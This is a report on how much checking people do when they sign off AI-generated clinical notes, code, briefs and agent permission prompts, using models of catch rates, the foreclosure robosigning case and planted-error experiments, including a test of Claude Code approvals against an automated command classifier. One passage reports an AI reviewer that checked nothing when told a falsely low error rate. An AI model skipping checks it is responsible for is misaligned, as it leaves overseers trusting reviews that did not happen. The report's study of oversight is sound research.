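# Human sign-off on AI-generated work: how much checking happens, and how it could be measured and improved

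## What a sign-off claims, and when it becomes a rubber stamp

When a named person signs off on a piece of work, they approve it and become answerable for it. They may do this by signing, clicking a button, merging code or filing a document. People have long signed work that others prepared, as when doctors sign what a typist transcribed or law partners sign what an associate wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write clinical notes, software and legal briefs. In this report, "draft" means the AI-generated work as it reaches the signer, before any human changes it. The signer is often the only person who sees the draft before it takes effect. How much the sign-off is worth depends on what the signer did before giving it, which the people who rely on it can rarely see.

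### Four approvals

Suppose software listens to a doctor's visit with a patient and writes the note, which the doctor then signs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation" in its *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024). The "or" matters because a doctor can accept an obligation without knowing much about what she has accepted. If a scribe wrote the note, only the doctor has to sign, and her signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. Since a 2025 update, a clinician must also sign to authenticate records that AI or dictation software transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. The next doctor to treat the patient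 relies on that signature. So do Medicare's claims reviewers, who may refuse payment if it is missing, according to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024).

An engineer signs off on code by merging it. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision, opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project that someone must approve and merge. By merging it, the engineer tells colleagues that the change is fit to build on. They will mostly build on it without rereading it, and customers will run it without having seen it.

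A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in law. The judge relies on that certification, and so does the opposing lawyer, who has to answer the cases the brief cites.

The click is the smallest of the four acts. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The user's approval only lets the program go ahead. It informs no one else, but others depend on it, such as the company whose database the command could delete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the prompts keep users safe, but also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

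### Answerability, checking and competence

Someone who relies on a sign-off usually takes it to mean that a person examined the work, could have found an error in it, and will answer for it if it is wrong. Any of these can be true without the others.

Doctors can be answerable for reports they haven't checked. CMPA's *Dictated but not read* (2016), from the association that defends Canadian physicians in legal disputes, describes transcribed reports that are marked "dictated but not read" when they go into a patient's record or to the referring physician. The doctor may review such a report days later, or never. She is competent to check it, and would probably spot a wrong dose or a missing "no" at once if she looked.

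The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have pulled the bundle apart on purpose. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a person can attach several different tags to a proposed change:

- "Signed-off-by" certifies origin. The signer wrote the code or has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. A maintainer who forwards somebody else's patch untouched can add the tag too. Despite its name, it certifies nothing about whether the code works.
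- "Acked-by" records approval, sometimes only of the part that touches the approver's own area.
- "Reviewed-by" means that the person carried out a technical review and knows of no issue that should keep the patch out. The reviewer expressly declines to give any "warranties or guarantees" that it will do its job.
- "Tested-by" means that the person ran the change successfully in some environment.
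- "Cc" means that the person had a chance to comment and did not.

A "Reviewed-by" tag means little more than that someone checked the work, and the reviewer has little beyond their reputation at stake. A "Cc" tag shows that a copy went to someone competent enough that they might well have found the flaw, but not that they read it.

For AI-written code, the Linux kernel's written policy again ties sign-off to review and responsibility. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag, and that the human submitter must review all the generated code, add the tag and take full responsibility. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0, and according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the developer who promised to write it down made no commitment to enforce it. The tag in the permanent record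 still certifies only the code's origin, so a later reader cannot tell from it whether the submitter read the code.

Competence is the hardest of the three to see from outside. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay that credits three AI tools as co-authors, Stein imagines an office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims a confident answer with legal citations, and sends an email relying on it. Skimming is a fault that an expert could correct by reading carefully. But even if this worker had read every line twice, he wouldn't have noticed an error, because he doesn't know what a sound answer would look like.

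Scrutiny is checking that could have changed the signer's decision if the draft had been wrong. The signer must apply relevant expertise to the draft, not just look at it, and must have the power to reject it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but has no practical capacity for independent judgment, perhaps because they lack time, evidence or authority.

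### Telling a rubber stamp from a careful approval

The definition of scrutiny turns on what the signer would have done with a bad draft. That makes it awkward to observe, because when the draft is good the careful signer and the careless one do the same thing: they approve it. The difference shows only across many drafts, some of them flawed. Rubber-stamping is approval that is about as likely for a flawed draft as for a sound one. (In CMS's manual, oddly, the one mark that expressly certifies that the provider has reviewed the document is a literal rubber stamp, which CMS allows only to authors whose physical disability keeps them from signing.)

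Four rates make the comparison exact. Prevalence is the share of drafts that contain the kind of error being checked for. The catch rate is the share of flawed drafts the signer corrects or rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts the signer wrongly rejects or alters. The approval rate is the share of all drafts the signer approves.

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 drafts, of which 50 (5%) are flawed, and each rejects 30. All the drafts Reviewer A rejects are flawed. Reviewer B chooses 30 at random, so on average 1.5 of them are flawed.

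| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts rejected, of 50 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Sound drafts rejected, of 950 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Flawed drafts among the 970 approved | 20 (2.1%) | 48.5 (5%) |

A manager who watches only the approval rate cannot tell A and B apart. The rate is realistic: Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. For whoever receives the drafts, the last row matters most. A draft is less than half as likely to be flawed once A has approved it, whereas B's approval does not change that likelihood.

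In general, write p for prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

chance that an approved draft is flawed = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When c equals f, the second expression equals p, and the approval carries no information. So you can't conclude much from a catch rate alone. A reviewer who rejects 60% of all work at random also has a catch rate of 60%, and his approvals are as uninformative as B's.

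The approval rate can limit how many errors a reviewer could be catching. He cannot reject more flawed drafts than he rejects in total, so where rejecting is the only way to stop an error, his catch rate c is at most (1 − approval rate) / p, where p is the prevalence of flawed drafts. With 97% approval and 5% prevalence, the maximum is 60%, which is Reviewer A's catch rate. If 20% of the drafts were flawed, nobody who approved 97% of them could be catching more than 15% of the errors. If only 3% were flawed, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The inference therefore depends on prevalence, which nobody knows in an ordinary workplace. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point, that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial, and the two should not be confused.

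The ceiling doesn't hold when signers fix drafts instead of rejecting them. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose and then signs has caught the error, but the note still counts as approved. Approval rates for clinical notes may therefore be near 100% however carefully doctors check them.

### Automation bias

One reason a signer might drift from A's behaviour towards B's is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is following output that is wrong. Stein gives the example of physicians who changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after consulting a decision-support program. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks a failing pump because no alarm has sounded.

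Both kinds of error also occur when people review drafts. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case commits the first kind, and a doctor who signs a note from which the software dropped the patient's penicillin allergy commits the second. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the lawyer can look up the invented case, but the doctor has to compare the note with her own memory of the visit. A single catch rate for all errors can hide a large difference between the two kinds.

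Rubber-stamping is a pattern in a person's approvals. It can come from automation bias, which is a tendency in that person, but also from quotas, deference to a boss or the volume of work.

### The foreclosure affidavits

The largest well-documented case of rubber-stamping was in home foreclosures and did not involve generative AI. In nearly half of US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house. An employee swears in an affidavit, from personal knowledge, that the borrower has defaulted and how much they owe. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so the affidavit took the place of a witness's testimony in court.

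After the housing crash, there were enormous numbers of foreclosure documents to sign. In June 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, a "limited signing officer" at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 400 documents a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining the Consequences of Mortgage Irregularities for Financial Stability and Foreclosure Mitigation* (2010) recounts that he signed at least some without reading them and testified that this was consistent with company policy.

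*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General, defines "robosigning" as signing documents automatically, without a due diligence review or verification of the facts. Bank of America's incomplete logs showed 809,000 documents over two years, and the ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. Many signers said they checked only whether the document named them as the signer. One department checked formatting and spelling. Quality control staff made sure the name stamps were straight and legible. Little of this checking was scrutiny, because none of it could have exposed a wrong debt.

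The signers were also answerable for the documents, but only in a minimal sense. A former vice president from an unrelated business unit testified that he had to sign foreclosure documents. A manager testified that, according to the vice president in charge, the information was already verified and she "just simply needed to locate the sticky" that marked where to sign. Many employees said they trusted a system to get the facts right, but none could effectively describe it to the investigators.

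In April 2011, the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, by the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, reported on about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 companies. It confirmed that signers often had not personally checked the documents. But the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their loans, and only a limited number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. GAO, the audit office of Congress, likewise noted that the regulators had not found such cases to be widespread. The signers' catch rate must have been close to zero, but most of what they approved was right anyway because that particular error was uncommon.

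It is uncertain how low the rate of wrongful foreclosures was. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS conceded that their sample was too small for a reliable estimate, and the examiners did not fully analyse payment histories. Other errors may have been more common. When the HUD Office of Inspector General checked the arithmetic in seven affidavits, it found inconsistent daily interest and discrepancies in the totals. Seven affidavits are a tiny sample, but one kind of error can be rare in a set of documents while another is common. The wrongful foreclosures that examiners found included those of military personnel protected by federal law, borrowers who had just filed for bankruptcy, and borrowers who were keeping up with a trial loan modification. A signer who opened the file might have stopped those cases. Whether or not the borrower was in default, a signer who swore to personal knowledge without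 having any made a false statement.

The evidence on whether people who sign AI drafts are in the same position is uneven. Theory predicts when checking should decline. Experiments with planted errors (mistakes put into drafts on purpose) directly measure how often reviewers catch them, though in artificial settings. Records of deployed tools cover millions of real approvals but seldom show which drafts were flawed. Court cases document failures in detail but leave out errors that someone caught in time. Surveys record what signers believe about their own habits. Fewer studies test whether anything makes reviewers check more.

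## Why theory predicts that checking will decline

Checking takes the signer's time on every draft but is useful only when the draft is flawed. As AI tools improve, flawed drafts become rarer, and several theories predict that people will then check less. Some of these theories assume that the signer calculates perfectly, and others that the signer is distracted or overloaded.

### What a check is worth to the signer

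Take a signer who considers only her own time and trouble. She checks a draft if

p × d × L > C

where p is the prevalence of errors, d is the chance that her check finds an error if there is one, L is what a missed error would cost her, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose the doctors at a clinic sign AI-written notes (the numbers are invented). A check takes three minutes and finds 60% of serious errors. A missed error takes up 200 minutes of the doctor's time on average, counting phone calls, corrections and the small chance of a complaint. If 4% of notes contain a serious error, a check saves her an average of 0.04 × 0.6 × 200 = 4.8 minutes, so she checks. Then the clinic buys a better model, and only 1% of notes contain a serious error. A check now saves her 1.2 minutes on average but still takes three, so she stops checking.

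| | Old model | Better model | Better model, triple volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes per month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Notes with a serious error | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Value of a check to the doctor | 4.8 min | 1.2 min | 1.2 min |
| Does she check? | Yes | No | No |
| Errors that get through | 16 | 10 | 30 |
| Errors that would get through if she always checked | 16 | 4 | 12 |

At the same volume, patients are better off with the better model, even though nobody reads the notes any more. At triple the volume, almost twice as many errors get through as with the worse model. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's harm, because people might otherwise have written the extra notes by hand and made their own errors. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that where errors do severe harm, the number of failures is what matters, and it rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate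 falls.

The 200 minutes are only the doctor's share of the loss. If the total loss from a missed error, including the patient's, is equivalent to 2,000 minutes, then a check at 1% prevalence prevents an expected loss of 12 minutes, four times as long as the check takes. The break-even prevalence is 2.5% for the doctor but 0.25% for everyone together. At any prevalence between those figures, the doctor has good reason to skip the check even though it would be in her patient's interest.

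Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a general version of this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, workers decide how much to check based on their own gains and losses, which differ from their institution's. Access to AI can then make some workers less valuable to the institution, even though nobody is biased or mistaken about the tool. The switch from checking to not checking can also be abrupt, so tiny differences in ability can lead to very different behaviour. In software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, "even for someone who intends to be careful."

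Real signers can also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks exponentially with time. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are flawed. If the model makes errors in 10% of drafts, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes. If it makes errors in 2%, he should check for about four. Either way, errors get through in 0.85% of drafts, so until the model is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile, improving it makes the work "faster, not cleaner". The exact result depends on the assumed search curve and on the worker weighing the whole 600 minutes. If he bore only 60 of them, the same formula implies he would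 check only if more than 10% of drafts were flawed.

To close the gap by paying for each correct draft, an employer would have to pay far more than the checking time is worth. With the clinic's numbers, and if the signer has no other reason to check, a three-minute check is worth his while only if each correct draft earns him the equivalent of 125 minutes of his time at 4% prevalence, or 500 minutes at 1%. He would collect nearly all of that pay even if he never checked. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. An employer can avoid this problem by planting known errors among the drafts. The proof extends work by Bastani and Cachon. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found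 that managers might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from either a better or a worse algorithm. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert and critical. This fits the expected-value account, but it would also fit if recruiters simply trusted the better tool too much.

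### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a signer who looks at every draft may miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have found it in experiments where people search for a target among distractors, such as a weapon in a baggage X-ray. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

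The usual explanation separates how well a person can tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before reporting a target (their threshold). Flawed drafts make a reviewer more suspicious on average, but some sound drafts look more suspicious than some flawed ones, so she has to choose a level of suspicion at which to object. Suppose her suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, with averages two standard deviations apart. If half the drafts are flawed, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting her threshold midway between the averages, where she catches 84% of flawed drafts and objects to 16% of sound ones. If 1% are flawed, the threshold that minimises mistakes is much higher, and she objects to only about one sound draft in 2,000 but catches just 10% of the flawed ones.

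The reviewer can spot errors as well as ever, but she has raised her threshold for flagging them because otherwise she would have too many false alarms to handle. But minimising the number of mistakes means treating a missed allergy as no worse than a needless query.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Shifts tended to be bigger in smaller studies, which suggests the pooled figure is too high.

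Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. If they are right, reviewers miss rare errors mainly because checking drafts that are nearly always fine is boring.

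It is uncertain how far these findings apply to signing drafts. Reading a legal brief is very different from searching for a letter T. The effect is also larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, which signers seldom do. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without such feedback, people do the opposite and start to count milder cases as clear ones become rare. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate the shift for signers. But real prevalence can also be far below the 2–5% used in most of the experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115%. Remedies exist but may be narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that inserting known targets mostly helped people find targets of the same kind.

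### More drafts than minutes

Motivation and attention don't matter much if there is no time to read. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the time available. (His L and C are different quantities from the L and C of the signer's calculation.)

The table is for a hypothetical reviewer who has six hours a day to check drafts, 5% of which are flawed. It uses Lijo's search formula, again with an average of five minutes to find an error.

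| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Chance of finding an error | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 91% | 0.14 |
| 90 | 4 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 21% | 11.8 |

Ten times as many drafts lead to nearly 90 times as many missed errors, because there are more errors to find and less time to find each one. The last row allows 72 seconds per draft, the pace at which Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure documents.

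The reviewer with 90 drafts could instead read 30 of them properly and approve the rest unread. On this curve, she would catch only 30% of all errors that way, compared with 55% by skimming all 90. But if she needs ten minutes to understand a case before she can spot any errors, skimming catches nothing and she should read the 30.

Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, offers some evidence from real work. Examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Hiring helps for a while, but if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps pace for only 2.6 years.

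The argument is strongest where nothing limits the number of drafts. One engineer can run several coding agents at once, and anyone can submit a paper or a patent application. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 2.7 times as many applications as in the previous month, a surge that the trade press linked to AI. The argument is weaker for a doctor's notes, because their number depends on how many patients she sees.

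Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models overloaded readers who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. They verify instead of trusting only when the expected damage from an error outweighs the effort of checking. As writing becomes nearly effortless, the number of papers they verify stays the same while the total keeps growing, so the verified share falls towards zero and readers rely on reputation instead. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, against 65% when it listed only the junior one. Readers might also trust an AI tool with a good reputation without checking its work. In his model, the trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

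### The verification dilemma

At the extreme, checking a draft fully means doing the work again. An analyst who rereads every source behind an AI-written summary saves very little time by not writing it himself. The verification dilemma is that a thorough check uses up the time the tool was meant to save, while skipping it gives up the assurance the sign-off is supposed to provide.

The best numbers come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Lijo reports that experts took 404 minutes to do a task in its public subset and 109 minutes to review a draft. If they review every draft at that pace, AI can make them at most about 3.7 times as fast, even if drafts are instant and perfect. With GPT-5, now an older model, they were only 1.12 times as fast, assuming they get one draft and redo the task themselves if the draft is unsatisfactory. Any speedup beyond 3.7 times would have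 to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less.

Still, 109 minutes is much less than 404, and many checks are quicker than that. A lawyer can look up in a minute or so whether a cited case exists. An engineer can run a test without reading the code. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial note-writing tools, and two of them produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. The doctor who made the call can tell at a glance that no examination took place. A signer faces no real dilemma over errors like these and has little excuse for missing them.

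Each easy check covers only one kind of error, though. A lawyer who confirms that a case exists still has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. More broadly, they argue that open-ended writing has no settled standard of correctness. A report can mislead its reader by leaving out relevant evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

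Omissions are the hardest errors to check for, because they leave nothing in the draft to look up. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

Using a second AI to check the work has not solved this problem. When Fox and colleagues asked AI judges to score a flawed note against its correct version, the judges did little better than chance if the flaw was an omission, though they did well on added or altered facts. Listing the facts from the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues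 mention a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. A doctor who has just seen the patient remembers, at least for a while, what the note should contain.

### Shared responsibility and the moral crumple zone

Adding a second reviewer can weaken the first one's reason to check. Suppose prevalence is back at 4% and the clinic's doctor believes that a pharmacist will catch 80% of whatever she misses. Her check is then worth about one minute to her instead of 4.8, so she skips it. The pharmacist may reason the same way about the doctor, in which case each relies on the other and neither checks. Bank of America's foreclosure signers similarly trusted that a system they couldn't describe had got the facts right.

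Even when two people both check the work, they may miss the same errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

With AI drafts, responsibility also spreads beyond the reviewers. Kasneci and Kasneci note that responsibility becomes harder to assign when different parties run the model, the interface and the daily operations. The person whose name is on the draft may still get the blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Naito summarises the idea as a human in the loop who absorbs responsibility without keeping meaningful control.

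Blame raises L, the signer's own loss from a missed error. This does little to encourage checking if d, the chance that her check finds the error, is low, because L is multiplied by d. If the doctor has no access to the recording and no time to reconstruct the visit, d might be 5% instead of 60%. At 4% prevalence, a three-minute check would then be worth 0.4 minutes to her, and L would have to rise from 200 minutes to 1,500 before she had reason to make it. A smaller increase would not make the check worthwhile and would only add to her loss from errors she could hardly have found.

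### When checking less is reasonable

The main objection to all this is that people should check less as a tool gets better. People don't usually check a pocket calculator's answers, and rereading good drafts takes time from other work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) formalizes this objection with a model in which a worker divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI accurately, then as it improves she spends less effort on each project, takes on more projects and gets more done in total.

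If she overrates the AI, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a better AI reduces total output. Lijo found a similar problem in an experiment on an AI reviewer, though this is not direct evidence about people. When he told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, but the true rate was 30%, it usually checked nothing and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let no wrong figures through.

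So a signer who wants to justify checking less needs to know the tool's error rate on this kind of draft, and finding that out takes a good deal of checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some threshold, the number of drafts she needs to audit is roughly three divided by the threshold, and she must find no errors in any of them. For Lijo's 0.85%, that comes to 352 drafts. The clinic would need about 120 for the doctor's own break-even of 2.5%, but about 1,200 for the 0.25% break-even that counts everyone's losses. Weeks without complaints can't replace the audit, because a signer who has stopped looking would not know about most of the errors she let through.

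Checking less is also different from not checking. A doctor who skims the family history so that she can compare every dose with her own orders spends less time reading, but she is still scrutinizing the doses, because a wrong one would change her decision. If she stops reading the notes altogether because audits have shown they are good enough, that may be sensible. But the assurance then comes from the audits, and her signature is still a rubber stamp if it implies that she read the note.

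## Experiments with planted errors

In an ordinary workplace, nobody knows which drafts contain errors, so nobody can count the errors a signer missed. An experimenter who plants the errors can measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

To get these numbers, the experimenter has to set conditions that would arise on their own in a workplace. She usually sets the error rate far above any realistic level, because with one error in a thousand drafts, each reviewer would have to check thousands of drafts. She also chooses the errors and how obvious they are. Reviewers are probably more careful than usual because they know they are in a study, but probably less careful because no patient or customer suffers if they miss an error. It's hard to say which effect is bigger.

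A low catch rate doesn't show that AI caused people to miss errors, because they might have made the same mistakes working alone. To attribute the misses to automation bias, an experimenter needs a group that does the task without the machine's output. Many experiments instead compare people who receive wrong output with people who receive correct output, which measures how far the output sways them. Others show everyone the same output and change only the label that says who produced it.

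### The flight simulator

The design comes from cockpit research. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers told both groups their ordinary instruments were 100% reliable. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map in front of them contradicted it. They still responded correctly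 to more events overall (88.7 out of 100, against 83.7), because the aid helped with the 88 events it got right.

Students differed widely in how often they followed wrong instructions. Of the students, 23% followed all six, compared with the roughly 8% expected if everyone had been equally likely to follow a wrong instruction. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a co-pilot reduced neither kind of error, as one might expect if each person relies on the other to check.

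### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran the largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions and reported it in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way.

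Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it is hard to say how close they came to rubber-stamping. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts in real work. If the testers rejected harmless commands at roughly the same rate, their approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by about 11%.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Assuming the borrowed false-alarm rate, an approval that late would lower the odds of danger by about 2%, so it would be almost no evidence that the command was safe.

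This may be direct evidence that scrutiny declines with exposure, but the late group might also have contained more people who clicked without reading from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even if it did, only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could count towards the 5%, and people who click without reading get through prompts faster. The catch rate could therefore fall even if no tester became less attentive. A better test would include only testers who reach, say, 80 prompts, and would randomly assign each one before the session to see the dangerous command at prompt 5 or prompt 75.

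Because each tester had only one planted error, the experiment also can't show whether, for example, about one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone read about one prompt in seven. Choosing different reviewers might help an employer in the first case but wouldn't in the second.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. But the code wasn't theirs, and a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. In the signer's calculation from the previous section, L was close to zero, so it made sense for them to click through. An engineer whose own production database is at risk has a better reason to read and might catch far more than 13.6%, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

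Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default in a product it sells. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews commands in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but Anthropic designed the comparison, and the people in it had nothing at stake.

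The testers caught a smaller share of the commands for which a second check was most needed. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. This doesn't quite settle whether to keep a person behind such a classifier, since someone who saw only a handful of prompts a day might read them more carefully.

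### Looking without knowing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found much higher catch rates for some errors. They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had written the statements containing these figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables. Each table came with a statement that, for example, a company's 2020 emissions in some category were 533 tonnes, "according to the AI", and the worker marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four statements were wrong and three were right.

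The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of the numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. They were far more likely to reject this correct figure than the one that broke the rules.

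These workers spent 48 seconds on the average table after the first three, and Beck and colleagues saw few signs of rushing, so it would be wrong to call them careless. Like Stein's office worker with the contract clause, they didn't know enough to judge the harder cases, and more effort would not have turned their looking into scrutiny.

Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task at random, and measured a fourth thing in a survey.

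Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the other half only had to click. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only clicked. This looks more like a higher threshold for marking a figure as wrong, which rare errors also produce, than the reduced engagement described in the paper's abstract.

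The AI got the first three tables right for half the workers and got all three wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the other seven. The result counts somewhat against the idea that a run of good drafts makes people complacent, though three tables is a very short run compared with 50 permission prompts.

Half the workers could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence on whether signers respond to incentives, because the chance of winning was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average worker.

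**Attitude to AI.** A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about how they felt about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI and automation, and were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways too, though the pattern held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

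The sceptics' advantage in accuracy probably depends on the high share of errors. Of the scored figures, 57% were wrong, so a worker who rejected all of them unread would have been 57% accurate. If only 5% had been wrong, the same suspicion would mostly have produced false alarms. Sceptics would still have caught more errors, but they might well have been less accurate overall.

### Doctors with flawed drafts and wrong advice

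Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics on a task closer to real sign-off. Each doctor received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's symptoms attributed to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

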